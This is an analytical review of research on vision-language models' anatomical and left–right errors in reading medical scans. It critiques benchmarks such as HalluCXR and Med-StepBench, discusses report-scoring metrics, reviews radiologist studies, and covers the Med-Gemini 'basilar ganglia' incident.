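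The clearest evidence comes from changing the question's wording. The researchers placed a letter, number or coloured dot on each of the two structures. When the question named both the structures and their markers, as in "Is the left kidney (A) below the stomach (B)?", no model scored above 60%, even with its best marker type. When the question mentioned only the markers, as in "Is the letter A below the letter B?", GPT-4o scored over 85% with letters and Pixtral over 75% with dots. The images and correct answers were the same in both versions. These two models could compare positions in a CT slice, but the organ names interfered.

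The same explanation doesn't fit the other two models, Janus Pro and Llama 3.2. They also did poorly with markers on a plain white background, so they had trouble with relative position in general.

### Unusual anatomy and newer models

The models in MIRP date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with the leading models of late 2026. The closest later study, *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025), used images of real patients instead of altered pictures. It paired 100 images of unusual anatomy with 100 images of typical anatomy and tested 25 models on simple questions about them. Average accuracy was 71% for typical anatomy and 28% for unusual anatomy. GPT-5 did best on the unusual images but got only 43.9% right, compared with 79.9% of the typical ones. Three medical students averaged 83.0% on the unusual images and 91.2% on the typical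 ones.

Many of the wrong answers described normal anatomy. When a patient's kidneys had fused into one, the models counted two in 96% of cases. They counted five fingers in 74% of images of hands with more than five. For patients with situs inversus, in which the organs are a mirror image of the usual arrangement, most models put the tip of the heart on the left.

Scores for typical anatomy probably overstate how well the models read images, because the expected answer is also the correct one. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got 87.0% of the typical images right but only 18.0% of the unusual ones, for which it gave the textbook answer 76.0% of the time. A model that always gave the textbook answer would show a more extreme version of this pattern.

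Larger models and longer reasoning hardly helped. The smallest version of Qwen3-VL, with 2 billion parameters, was 25.0% accurate on unusual anatomy, and the largest, with 235 billion, was 25.9% accurate. Changing the amount of reasoning changed the scores of three leading models by 1 to 4 points. Saying in the prompt that the anatomy might be unusual raised the scores of all but one model in that comparison by 4 to 14 points, and the remaining model got worse. When Mayer and colleagues reversed the language prior, the gap between typical and unusual images also reversed, which supports their view that expectations cause many of the errors.

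Models newer than GPT-5 are much better at some spatial judgements on scans. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models could detect misalignment between two kinds of MRI scan. Without any worked examples, GPT-6 Astra scored 91.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 76.3%, while the small medical model MedGemma 1.5 performed at chance. As in MIRP with markers, models can't guess an answer from an organ's name. The results show that the best models can compare positions on scans, but the task doesn't test whether they would do so when the scan contradicts textbook anatomy.

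*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) describes a way to flip ordinary photographs for a model without changing any pixels. Vision encoders attach a code for horizontal and vertical position to each patch of an image, and the study mirrored only the horizontal codes. In five open models, this changed between 83% and 96% of the left–right answers the researchers analysed, while mirroring the position numbers in the language model changed at most 2.5%. Models can evidently take left and right from the image, at least when the objects in it have no usual side.

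### Mirrored organs and mirrored files

A model can name the liver's side without using the image because the liver is nearly always on the right, but it cannot do this reliably for effusions, which occur on both sides. The strong prior that MIRP exposed is therefore unlikely to explain most laterality errors in X-ray reports. When the anatomy is normal, a more likely cause is misbinding or a failure to convert the viewer's left into the patient's right.

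A model's prior about where organs sit becomes dangerous when a patient's anatomy is unusual, whether from birth, after surgery or because a tumour has displaced an organ. Situs inversus, in which the organs are mirrored left to right, affects about one person in 10,000. A model that always put the heart on the left would be right for almost everyone else, so a test on ordinary patients would be very unlikely to reveal the problem. Horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are fused, is more common, at about one person in 500, but a benchmark of 1,000 patients would still contain only about two cases.

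An image mirrored by mistake could cause a similar failure. A radiologist might notice the heart on the wrong side and check the marker on the film. A model that filled in the heart's usual position from its training data would miss this warning. If it then read the effusion's side from the mirrored image, it would report a normally placed heart and an effusion on the wrong side, and nothing in the text would look unusual.

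## Error counts on chest X-rays and other scans

Researchers measure how often a model makes mistakes on ordinary scans by giving it many real scans and counting the errors in what it writes. Swapping or flipping an image shows what the model relies on, but not how often it makes mistakes. Hallucination rates published in 2026 for chest X-rays include figures as low as 0.3% and as high as 82.3%. Much of the gap arises because researchers asked the models for different things and counted different things as errors.

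### How HalluCXR counts errors

The highest rates come from a benchmark of six models. Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, used 856 frontal chest X-rays of 220 patients from the MIMIC-CXR collection. Of these, 153 were normal, 212 had one finding, 241 had two or three, and 250 had four or more. The models responded to three prompts about each X-ray, giving 15,408 outputs:

- Report: describe all visible findings, with their location and severity.
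- Yes/no: is there evidence of one named finding?
- Differential diagnosis: list the diseases that could explain the image.

Five of the models write text. The sixth, BiomedCLIP, compares the X-ray with a fixed list of findings and outputs the ones that match well enough.

Wang and Li counted errors in two ways. A program searched each output for 12 findings, allowing for phrases such as "no evidence of", and compared the result with CheXpert labels extracted from the radiologist's report. An output counted as hallucinated if it added or left out a finding. Gemini then checked the outputs of five of the models against the labels and the radiologist's reports, sorted the errors into eight types and rated each from 1 (minor) to 3 (dangerous). Wang and Li's example of level 2 is a real finding on the wrong side, and their example of level 3 is a pneumothorax (air around the lung) invented on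 a normal X-ray.

| Error type | Meaning | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | A finding absent from the reference | 22,560 |
| Omission | A missing finding | 13,542 |
| Reasoning error | A wrong clinical inference | 2,921 |
| Severity distortion | A finding described as too mild or too severe | 1,888 |
| Detail fabrication | Invented specifics | 1,311 |
| Spatial error | A wrong side or location | 1,299 |
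| Template overfitting | Generic text | 1,218 |
| Self-contradiction | Conflicting statements | 149 |

Wang and Li used GPT-5.1 as a second judge, so they had neither judge mark GPT-5.1's own outputs, and its counts come from the program alone. But they let Gemini judge the outputs of Gemini 3 Flash.

### What the overall rates measure

The table shows the percentage of outputs in which the program found at least one error, and the percentage with at least one error of the highest severity.

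| Model | Report | Yes/no | Differential | All three | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 79.1 | 27.6 | 79.1 | 61.9 | 36.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 81.7 | 20.9 | 98.8 | 67.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.9 | 29.8 | 96.5 | 71.1 | 46.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.7 | 20.8 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 43.0 |
| InternVL2 | 97.2 | 33.9 | 98.6 | 76.6 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2-VL | 83.2 | 65.0 | 98.8 | 82.3 | 80.2 |

The prompt asking for a differential diagnosis inflates the overall rate. A good differential names diseases that the patient turns out not to have. If an X-ray shows an opacity, a sensible answer might include both pneumonia and oedema (fluid in the lung tissue), and the program would count each one missing from the labels as a fabrication. Wang and Li acknowledge that this prompt may encourage speculation. Without it, the overall rates would range from 51% to 74%. Asking for a report doesn't encourage speculation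 in the same way, but 79% to 97% of the reports still had an error.

Those reports may have been mostly right, because a single mistake makes the whole report count as hallucinated. Suppose a model is right about each of the 12 findings 90% of the time, independently. It gets all 12 right in only 0.9¹² ≈ 28% of reports, so its hallucination rate is 72%. A hospital can use this rate to work out how many reports would need correcting, but not what share of the statements are wrong.

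The yes/no results have a different problem, which is that the right answer was "yes" for 79% of the questions, so a model that always answered "yes" would be wrong only 21% of the time. Gemini and LLaVA-NeXT had the lowest error rates of the six models, at 20.8% and 20.9%, but their balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on "yes" and "no" cases, was 52.7% and 50.0%, close to chance. GPT-5.1 made more errors but had a balanced accuracy of 74.2%. Wang and Li recommend yes/no questions as an easy first defence because they cut the hallucination rate by an average of 55 percentage points. Much of that drop would occur even if the model read the scans no better, since a yes/no question gives it only one finding to get wrong.

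### How far to trust the labels and the judge

The labels describe radiologists' reports and may not match the images. In an earlier check of 120 MIMIC-CXR images, chosen to balance the findings, two radiologists each disagreed with the assigned label on at least 49. Wang and Li found that treating uncertain labels as negative raised the rates by only 0.5 to 1.6 points, but this doesn't test the effect of labels that are wrong but not marked uncertain.

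The two authors, who have training in clinical informatics, annotated 250 outputs. The program's results closely matched theirs, with an F1 of 0.959. This supports the keyword matching but isn't an independent check by radiologists of what the X-rays show.

Gemini did much worse as a judge. Of 38 outputs that the annotators considered free of errors, it marked 34 as hallucinated. Its F1 was 0.907, while a judge that marked every output as hallucinated would have scored 0.90. Its severity ratings were within one level of the annotators' in 97.1% of cases, but the scale has only three levels, so only confusing "minor" with "dangerous" would count as a larger miss. The severe error rates are therefore less reliable than the program's counts.

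Wang and Li also ran the open models with 4-bit quantisation, which saves memory by storing each parameter with only 16 possible values. This can reduce accuracy, and they didn't test the uncompressed versions. All six models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, so the rates aren't reliable estimates for current systems.

### Normal X-rays and common findings

On normal X-rays, the program found errors in 7.6% of BiomedCLIP's outputs and in 43.4% (Qwen2-VL) to 89.1% (Gemini) of the other models' outputs. All of these errors were fabrications, because normal X-rays have no abnormalities to omit.

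The error rate here also depends on the type of question. LLaVA-NeXT's rate on normal X-rays was 69.3%, or roughly 318 faulty outputs. The correct answer to every yes/no question about a normal X-ray was "no", but LLaVA-NeXT nearly always answered "yes", so it got almost all 153 wrong. It also made errors in 98.8% of all its differentials. Subtracting the faulty yes/no answers and differentials leaves between 12 and 22 faulty reports out of 153, so when asked simply to describe a normal X-ray, LLaVA-NeXT invented a finding only about 8% to 14% of the time.

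By the same calculation, at least about 103 of Gemini's 153 reports on normal X-rays contained an invented finding. Gemini had about 409 faulty outputs on these X-rays, and at most 306 of them could have been yes/no answers or differential diagnoses.

Wang and Li conclude that hallucinations are most severe on normal X-rays, where 51.9% were at the highest severity, compared with 27.4% to 43.8% on abnormal ones. This depends partly on their scale, which uses inventing a serious disease in a healthy patient as its example of the highest severity. Averaged over the six models, however, outputs contained severe errors most often on X-rays with one finding (65%, against 58% for normal ones). Gemini was the only model with its highest rate on normal X-rays.

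Models tended to invent common findings and miss rare ones. They most often invented lung opacity (29.6%), pleural effusion (28.2%) and an enlarged heart (24.1%). They missed 79.8% of cases of enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the central shadow that includes the heart, along with 75.0% of fractures and 71.2% of pneumothoraces. This pattern would follow if models wrote the phrases that are most common in their training data. The figures for rare findings come from few images, though, with only 21 showing a pneumothorax and 18 a fracture. Some figures may also reflect differences in wording, because the program can count both an omission and a fabrication when a model calls an enlarged cardiomediastinum an enlarged heart.

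### Confidence and length as warning signs

If models knew when they were likely to be wrong, a hospital could have a radiologist check only the doubtful outputs. Wang and Li asked for a confidence from 0% to 100% with every answer and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. With the outputs sorted into groups by confidence,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

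where n_b is the number of outputs in group b and N is the total. Qwen2-VL claimed 100% confidence in 89% of its responses, and 73.6% of those contained an error. That group alone contributes about 0.89 × 0.736 = 0.66 to its ECE of 0.725. GPT-5.1 had an ECE of 0.411 and Gemini had the lowest, at 0.113.

This comparison is harsh on long reports because a model may give its confidence in the main finding, while the accuracy score requires every finding to be right. If the model in the earlier example, which is 90% accurate on each finding, reported 90% confidence, its confidence would exceed its accuracy score by 62 points.

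Length looked like a better warning sign. Outputs with errors averaged 1,297 characters and clean ones 402. Wang and Li used the AUC to measure how well length separates the two groups. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty output is longer than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 0.782 over all models and reached 0.908 for InternVL2. A cut-off of 745 characters caught 68.7% of the faulty outputs and wrongly flagged 10.7% of the clean ones.

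But length depends heavily on the question type. Gemini's yes/no answers averaged 187 characters, while its differentials averaged 1,834 and nearly always contained an error. Ranking Gemini's outputs by question type alone, with yes/no answers first and differentials last, gives an AUC of about 0.91, slightly better than the 0.898 that Wang and Li obtained from length.

Wang and Li partly control for this by calculating the AUC separately for each type of question. It falls to 0.789 for differentials, 0.645 for reports and 0.449 for yes/no answers. These figures still combine all six models, and BiomedCLIP distorts them. Its differentials averaged 128 characters because it only lists findings, and the published rates imply that it produced about two-thirds of all the clean ones. Even if length were unrelated to errors within BiomedCLIP or among the other five models, this difference would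 produce an AUC of about 0.77. They give no AUC for a single model answering a single type of question, which is what a hospital using one model to draft reports would need.

### Combining six models

A vote among models can remove some errors if the models make different ones. Wang and Li kept a finding only if enough of the six models reported it. They also tried giving more weight to well-calibrated models and to models that had been accurate for that finding.

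| Rule | Fabrication rate | Omission rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one model | 32.9% | 12.4% | 0.439 |
| At least two models | 14.9% | 30.0% | 0.527 |
| At least three models | 5.4% | 53.0% | 0.518 |
| At least four models | 0.8% | 72.7% | 0.413 |
| Weighted by calibration | 9.9% | 35.8% | 0.563 |
| Weighted by accuracy for each finding | 5.0% | 51.9% | 0.534 |

The last rule gives the paper's main figure, an 84.8% reduction in fabrication. The baseline is the rule in the first row, which accepts a finding if any of the six models reports it. Few hospitals would combine models that way, and the comparison doesn't show how much better the vote is than the best single model. The last rule also missed more than half of the real findings. Wang and Li describe the ensemble as a filter to use before a radiologist reads the X-ray.

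They see room for improvement because a selector that always picked the right model for each finding would reach an F1 of 99.9%. That is weak evidence, because such a selector would score 100% with one model that always answered "yes" and another that always answered "no", even though neither used the X-ray.

Voting on findings also can't correct a finding reported on the wrong side. If two models report a left pleural effusion and one reports a right pleural effusion, "pleural effusion" receives three votes because the count doesn't include the side.

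### Misplaced findings in the totals

Spatial errors make up 1,299 of the 44,888 errors in HalluCXR, or 2.9%. The category includes findings placed in the wrong lobe as well as on the wrong side, but the figure probably still understates how often the models misplaced findings.

The program checks only whether the output mentions a finding, so it can't detect a misplaced one. Gemini, which evaluated every model except GPT-5.1, therefore identified all 1,299 spatial errors. The total error count includes 5,342 errors by GPT-5.1, none of which could be classified as spatial. Without them, the spatial share of errors rises to 3.3%. Gemini also didn't have the images, so it could detect a wrong side only when the radiologist's report stated the correct one. It may have recorded some swaps as two errors, a fabrication and an omission. Spatial error counts ranged from 578 for InternVL2 to 33 for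 BiomedCLIP.

The share is also low because its denominator includes findings that can't be misplaced, either because the model missed them or because they have no side, such as an enlarged heart. A more useful measure would divide the misplaced findings by all correctly detected findings that have a side, but the published counts don't allow this calculation.

*Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) reports a test in which models drew a box around a structure on a named side, such as the left kidney. A box counted as a side swap if its centre was in the wrong half of the image. With 56 usable boxes per model, GPT-5.1 swapped sides about three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5.5 never did. Random placement would swap sides about half the time, so GPT-5.1 was probably using the viewer's left and right instead of the patient's. That would be a conversion error rather than a binding error.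 GPT-5.5's boxes were still imprecise, with an average overlap of 0.24 with the correct boxes (the shared area divided by the combined area of the two boxes).

Letting the judge see the image can introduce the same mistake. In *MedGround* (2026), a vision-language model checked descriptions of chest X-rays and rejected some correct ones because it confused left and right. Giving the model the radiologists' convention for left and right raised the pass rate from 88.95% to 97.22%.

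Human raters have found location errors to be common in some models. *Evaluating the diagnostic accuracy of vision language models for neuroradiological image interpretation* (2025) reports incorrect anatomical classification in 51% of cases for Llama 3.2 and 43% for Qwen 2.5. These were brain scans, and the percentages count cases rather than individual errors, so they can't be compared directly with HalluCXR's 2.9%. The stronger models in that study, Gemini 2.0 and OpenAI's o1, more often described findings inaccurately or overlooked disease.

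### Seeing a lesion and placing it

*Med-StepBench* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes findings that don't exist from findings in the wrong place more clearly than some other classifications do. It covers PET/CT scans of cancer patients. PET shows where an injected tracer collects, often in tumours, and CT shows the anatomy. The paper defines lesion fabrication as reporting a lesion where none exists, and lesion mislocalisation as assigning a real lesion to the wrong organ. Spatial hallucination is a separate error, in which left and right are confused within the correct organ.

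The benchmark has 12,500 scans and more than a million image-statement pairs. For each pair, the model must decide whether the statement fits the image. The statements cover four steps of a radiologist's work: recognising which organs are in view, identifying lesions, describing their features and reaching a diagnosis. The table gives F1 scores for detecting false statements in English, without extra background information. The last row is calculated from the ratio of false to true statements in the dataset.

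| Model | Organs | Lesions | Features | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| LLaVA-Med | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Rejecting every statement | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The best models were almost perfect at the first step, which contains 97% of the pairs. This step is much easier than MIRP's task of judging relative positions in flipped CT slices, because a typical false statement says that an image of the head and neck shows the kidneys. Scores were much lower in the later steps. In the features step, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 84% of the false statements, but its precision of 0.56 implies that it also rejected about 66% of the true ones.

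Nguyen and colleagues report one score per step, which combines fabricated lesions with misplaced ones, so the results give less information about placement than the definitions suggest. To make false statements about lesions, they named a different abnormality in the same or a nearby region, or denied that there was any abnormality. For features, they replaced details such as size and tracer uptake. Their description of the method doesn't mention swapping left and right, so a low score in the features step isn't evidence of laterality errors.

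Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether a written explanation made models more likely to accept a false statement. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 88% of the false statements with no explanation and 70% with one written by a clinician. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 96% to 74%. Explanations written by a language model had little effect on either, but they reduced the detection rate of Med-Flamingo, an older medical model, from 84% to 24%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the clinicians' wording had a stronger effect because it resembled real reports.

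Classifications can also rank errors by the harm they could cause. In *A Clinically-Informed Framework for Evaluating Vision-Language Models in Radiology Report Generation*, Guan, Hou and colleagues (2024) worked with physicians to assign low, medium or high risk to 12 types of error. They applied the scheme to three models' reports on 685 expert-annotated MIMIC-CXR cases and combined the results into a risk-weighted score called CREST. HalluCXR also rates severity, but it uses Gemini to assign each rating. Having physicians set the levels in advance makes the scoring more consistent and lets other doctors challenge the weights.

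### How report metrics score a wrong side

Developers often compare report-writing models using automatic metrics, which score a model's report against the radiologist's. Suppose the radiologist writes "Moderate right pleural effusion" and the model writes "Moderate left pleural effusion". ROUGE-L, an older metric for summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Here that is three words out of four, so the score is 0.75. The paraphrase "Moderate fluid around the right lung" is correct but shares only two words in order with the radiologist's report. Its precision is 2/6 and its recall 2/4, so it scores 0.40, lower than the report that puts the effusion on the wrong side.

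A report whose only error is naming the wrong side would get a perfect score based on CheXpert labels, which don't record sides. A score based on RadGraph, which extracts medical terms and the relations between them, would give the report partial credit for the matching terms.

CRIMSON, the metric described earlier, gives a moderate effusion a weight of 0.5 and adds a penalty of 0.5 for the wrong side. The report scores

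[0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5)] / 0.5 = 0.5.

A report that wrongly calls the X-ray normal scores 0. Baharoon and colleagues give partial credit because a finding with a wrong detail can still draw the radiologist's attention to the abnormality. Partial credit makes sense if a radiologist checks the X-ray, but less so if a doctor acts on the report directly. If the judge treats the two effusions as different findings, the score drops to −0.33.

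The fixed penalty can also give a more dangerous error a higher score. A tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air compresses the heart and lungs, has a weight of 1. If it is the only finding and the report puts it on the wrong side, the score is 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67. This is higher than the score for the misplaced effusion, although a doctor might have to treat the pneumothorax with a needle within minutes.

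CRIMSON and GREEN, which both use a language model to count errors, ranked the reports as radiologists did in the three cases about location that CheXbert failed. Six other metrics, including ROUGE-L and RadGraph, got none right. CRIMSON's developers chose these cases, but tests on other scans had similar results. In *Beyond Fluency* (2026), swapping anatomical locations in spine MRI reports lowered the scores of standard metrics by 5.3%, but harmless paraphrasing lowered BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words, by 6.6% and BLEU, which counts matching phrases, by 14.2%. In *CT-FineBench* (2026), inserting wrong locations or sizes into CT reports barely changed their BERTScore, RadGraph and RaTEScore results.

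Scoring the sides separately is one way to reveal these errors. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a version of RadGraph that keeps only the terms "left", "right", "left lung" and "right lung", and whatever connects to them, before comparing the reports. Another way is to compare individual findings, but a finding on both sides can be written as one item or two. *RadMatch* (2026) gives the example of a model that lists a left and a right effusion separately where the radiologist wrote "bilateral effusion". Its method matches both to the single phrase, so the model isn't penalised for the difference in wording.

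### Models built to write radiology reports

The models in HalluCXR are mostly general-purpose, and specialised ones can do better. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, tested five medical models on X-rays of 478 emergency patients in Seoul. Three thoracic radiologists rated the reports without knowing who or what had written them. Each patient had a same-day chest CT, which was a better reference for individual findings than labels from X-ray reports.

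| Source of report | Median words | Unacceptable, clinically significant miss | Acceptable with at most minor edits | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 5 | 13.9% | 74.3% | 0.1% |
| AIRead | 10 | 5.3% | 84.5% | 0.3% |
| MedGemma | 275 | 16.8% | 71.4% | 5.4% |
| MAIRA-2 | 19 | 24.5% | 65.6% | 17.4% |
| MedVersa | 46 | 25.9% | 63.7% | 12.3% |
| Lingshu | 32 | 43.0% | 41.1% | 11.0% |

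The hallucination rates are far lower than HalluCXR's because Lim and colleagues defined hallucination much more narrowly. They counted only information that no one could obtain from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier scan or a detail of the patient's history. They counted an invented effusion as a diagnostic error instead. By this definition, MAIRA-2 had the highest rate even though its reports were short, less than a tenth as long as MedGemma's. A possible reason, according to the supplement by Lim and colleagues, is that Microsoft designed MAIRA-2 to use earlier scans and side views, and it received neither in this test.

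AIRead did better than the radiologists on most measures, but the comparison may favour it. A co-author of the study works for Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead. The radiologists' reports came from routine work, some of them written during a national doctors' strike that increased the workload. But some radiologists may have seen the CT before finishing the report, which would have helped them.

The CT results confirm that models over-report common findings. MedGemma reported a lung opacity in 116 of 221 patients whose CT showed none, and a pleural effusion in 69 of 276 patients without one. AIRead's specificity for effusions was 92.0%, compared with MedGemma's 75.0%. AIRead found 68.3% of effusions, while the radiologists' reports mentioned 43.1%. Neither the models nor the radiologists detected any of the ten cases of miliary nodules, which are tiny spots scattered through the lungs. Some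 findings visible on CT are too faint to see on an X-ray, so not every miss is an error in reading the image.

Lim and colleagues did not report laterality errors separately. Radiologists could lower a report's acceptability score for naming the wrong side, but the score also reflects other errors. For the comparison with CT, a program extracted only whether each finding was present, so a right effusion reported on the left counted as a correct detection. *Anatomy-Guided Radiology Report Generation With Pathology-Aware Regional Prompts* reports that a model using features from separate anatomical regions identifies the correct side more reliably, but the evidence comes from comparing individual reports. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, which studies the RadVLM report-writing model, cautions that finding laterality errors still requires expert review.

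## Reported incidents and studies with radiologists

Error counts on stored scans don't account for the radiologist who would normally check a draft report before a doctor acted on it. Published incidents and studies with radiologists give some evidence on whether that check catches errors.

### The "basilar ganglia" report

In May 2024, Google introduced a family of medical models called Med-Gemini in a research paper and a blog post. Both included a report by the model on a head CT scan that listed an "old left basilar ganglia infarct". An infarct is tissue that has died from loss of blood supply. The brain has basal ganglia, which are clusters of nerve cells deep inside it that help control movement, and a basilar artery, which supplies blood to the brainstem, but it has no basilar ganglia.

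Google had chosen the example to show a success. Corrado and Barral (2024) wrote in *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* that the model had found an abnormality missing from the radiologist's original report.

Bryan Moore, a neurologist, spotted the mistake and told Google. The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025) reports that the company changed "basilar" to "basal" in the blog post without announcing it, and that employees told Moore it was a typo. After he criticised the edit in public, Google restored the model's wording and added a caption calling "basilar" a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model learned from its training data. The caption also says the report's meaning is unchanged. The paper still contained the error when The Verge published its article in August 2025.

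Critics disputed both parts of this explanation. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, thought the error was much more likely to be a hallucination than a typo. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer at the hospital group Providence, called it "super dangerous" and said he didn't trust people to catch such mistakes at every level of review.

Google may be right that the error came from the training data but wrong about the meaning, because the error could still mislead a reader. In this report the danger was probably small, because an old infarct needs no emergency treatment and most doctors would guess which structure was meant. In a report on a new stroke, the word "basilar" could suggest a blocked artery to the brainstem, which is an emergency.

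### Image error or text error?

The phrase resembles an illusory conjunction, except that it combines words instead of visual features. A visual binding error would have put a real infarct in the wrong place, for example in the basal ganglia instead of the brainstem.

The rest of the phrase supports Google's account of the cause. The basal ganglia are on both sides of the brain, so "left" makes sense, while the basilar artery is a single vessel near the midline. Infarcts also occur in tissue, not in arteries. Changing "basilar" to "basal" therefore gives a normal radiological phrase, but changing "ganglia" to "artery" doesn't. Radiologists usually dictate their reports, and speech recognition software could easily mistake "basal" for the similar-sounding "basilar".

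The caption doesn't include a count of how often the wrong phrase occurs in the training reports. Several tests could settle the matter:

- **Search the training reports.** If 2% of their references to the basal ganglia said "basilar", a model that imitated them would make the error at about that rate. A much higher rate would need another explanation.
- **Remove the scan.** Given only the words "old left basilar", a model that had learned the phrase from text should still assign a high probability to "ganglia".
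- **Change the scan.** If the model wrote "basilar ganglia" just as often when the basilar artery was out of view, the artery's appearance could not be the cause.
- **Read the scan again.** Independent neuroradiologists could check whether the infarct is really in the left basal ganglia. If it is somewhere else, the report also contains a location error.

A text error is the more likely explanation, based on the public evidence. The type of error matters for prevention because a program that checks reports against a list of anatomical terms would catch "basilar ganglia" but miss "old right basal ganglia infarct" in a report on a patient whose infarct was on the left.

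### What a single incident can show

The Med-Gemini paper was published with a false term even though it had more than 50 authors and medical professionals reviewed it beforehand. The case does not show that the error hurt anyone. *Incident 1164* in the AI Incident Database lists one news article and refers only to patients whose care "could be affected".

The case also doesn't show how often Med-Gemini makes such errors. Google selected the example, and measuring a rate would require checking every report in a known sample. Two examples in The Verge from Judy Gichoya, a radiology researcher at Emory University, don't give a rate either, but in both, the answers from Google's MedGemma depended on the wording of the question. The model answered correctly about a rib X-ray when Gichoya's question included the patient's age and sex, but it described a normal chest when she asked only what it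 saw. In the other example, rewording a question about gas under the diaphragm led the model to invent several diagnoses.

Incident collections probably also under-represent laterality errors. Moore could recognise "basilar ganglia" as wrong without the scan, but "left pleural effusion" is a normal phrase, so detecting an error in it requires checking the image or the patient. Harm from laterality errors is better documented in medicine generally. *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies* cites a wrong-side amputation and the removal of a patient's only working kidney as examples of what confusing the sides can cause.

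### Drafts compared with radiologists' reports

Researchers can measure how often drafts contain errors by having radiologists review machine-written and human reports without telling them which is which. The largest recent comparison of this kind tested MAIRA-X, a model that Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic trained on 2.4 million chest X-ray examinations. Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*, had nine radiologists review 600 examinations, with three radiologists on each, and 561 examinations remained after exclusions. Unlike the models in the Seoul emergency study, MAIRA-X had the patient's earlier X-ray and report when they were available.

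| Share of reports with | Radiologists | MAIRA-X |
|---|---|---|
| A critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| A critical error, after senior review | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| An omission | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| An error in an existing sentence | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| No changes needed | 84.6% | 79.3% |

For the second row, the three most senior radiologists re-examined every case that anyone had marked as critical and decided by majority. This lowered both rates but widened the relative gap. MAIRA-X went from having about one and a half times as many reports with critical errors as the radiologists to having about two and a half times as many.

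Half the examinations came from a set that the researchers had selected to include more catheters and tubes, and both people and the model made more errors on that set. The rates are therefore not estimates for routine practice.

The results don't include a separate rate for laterality errors. The category "an error in an existing sentence" combines wrong locations with wrong severity, invented findings and wrong causes. The results for tubes give some indirect evidence, because the main thing to report about a tube is the position of its tip. MAIRA-X was weak at recognising badly placed tubes, and Sharma and colleagues advise radiologists to verify every reported position on the image.

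More than 80% of the errors were marked by only one of the three radiologists who reviewed the reports. In one case, two reviewers corrected the same sentence about a catheter but gave different locations for its tip. A published error rate therefore depends on how many people check each report and how the researchers combine the reviewers' opinions.

Error rates from different studies are only roughly comparable. *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023) reports a clinically significant error in 19.9% of drafts from Flamingo-CXR, an earlier model. That is far above MAIRA-X's 4.6%, but the two studies used different patients, reviewers and definitions.

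Radiologists also disagree with researchers about which errors matter. For *RadMatch*, researchers planted errors in reports, all intended to be clinically significant, and four radiologists marked the errors they noticed. The radiologists judged 71% of the hallucinations insignificant, often because the added finding was benign. Wrong locations made up at most 6% of the errors they marked, but that share depends partly on which errors the researchers planted, so it doesn't measure how often location errors normally occur.

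Clearly written reports can still be inaccurate. In the Seoul study, Lim and colleagues also had radiologists rate the clarity of each report. They rated 88.0% of Lingshu's reports as clear, compared with 78.1% of radiologist-written reports, although Lingshu had by far the highest rate of unacceptable misses.

### Drafts in daily use

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a model that drafts reports on X-rays of any part of the body. Radiologists at Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals in Illinois, used it in routine care for 11,980 examinations between November 2023 and April 2024, about four-fifths of them chest X-rays. The researchers compared these examinations with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they started using the drafts.

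The draft appeared within seconds in the radiologists' usual software. They could edit it, and had to attest that they had interpreted the images independently. Average reporting time fell by 15.5%, from 189 to 160 seconds, but 7 of the 22 radiologists were slower with the drafts, according to a table in the supplement by Huang and colleagues.

Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the final reports for quality, half from before the change and half from after it, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in accuracy. Addenda, the notes that radiologists add to correct a signed report, were similarly rare, with 16 before the change and 17 after.

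The addenda are weak evidence of safety because there were so few. The ratio of the two rates has a rough 95% interval of about 0.5 to 2.1, so the true rate of addenda could have halved or doubled. Radiologists also add an addendum only if somebody notices the error. At the Mayo Clinic, senior reviewers found critical errors in 1.2% of the radiologists' original reports, about nine times Northwestern's rate of addenda. The hospitals and definitions differ, but the gap suggests that most serious errors are never corrected.

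The peer review is better evidence, but it covered the finished reports, not the drafts. Radiologists changed a median of 31 words per 100 in chest drafts and 63 per 100 in other drafts. They clearly didn't just accept the drafts, though many of the changes may have been stylistic. The published results don't include how many errors the drafts contained or how many the radiologists removed.

They also contain no count of laterality errors. Reviewers sorted disagreements into context, extraneous content and omissions. Their instructions gave a pneumothorax on the wrong side as an example of what to write in the comment box, so it might be possible to count laterality errors from the comments.

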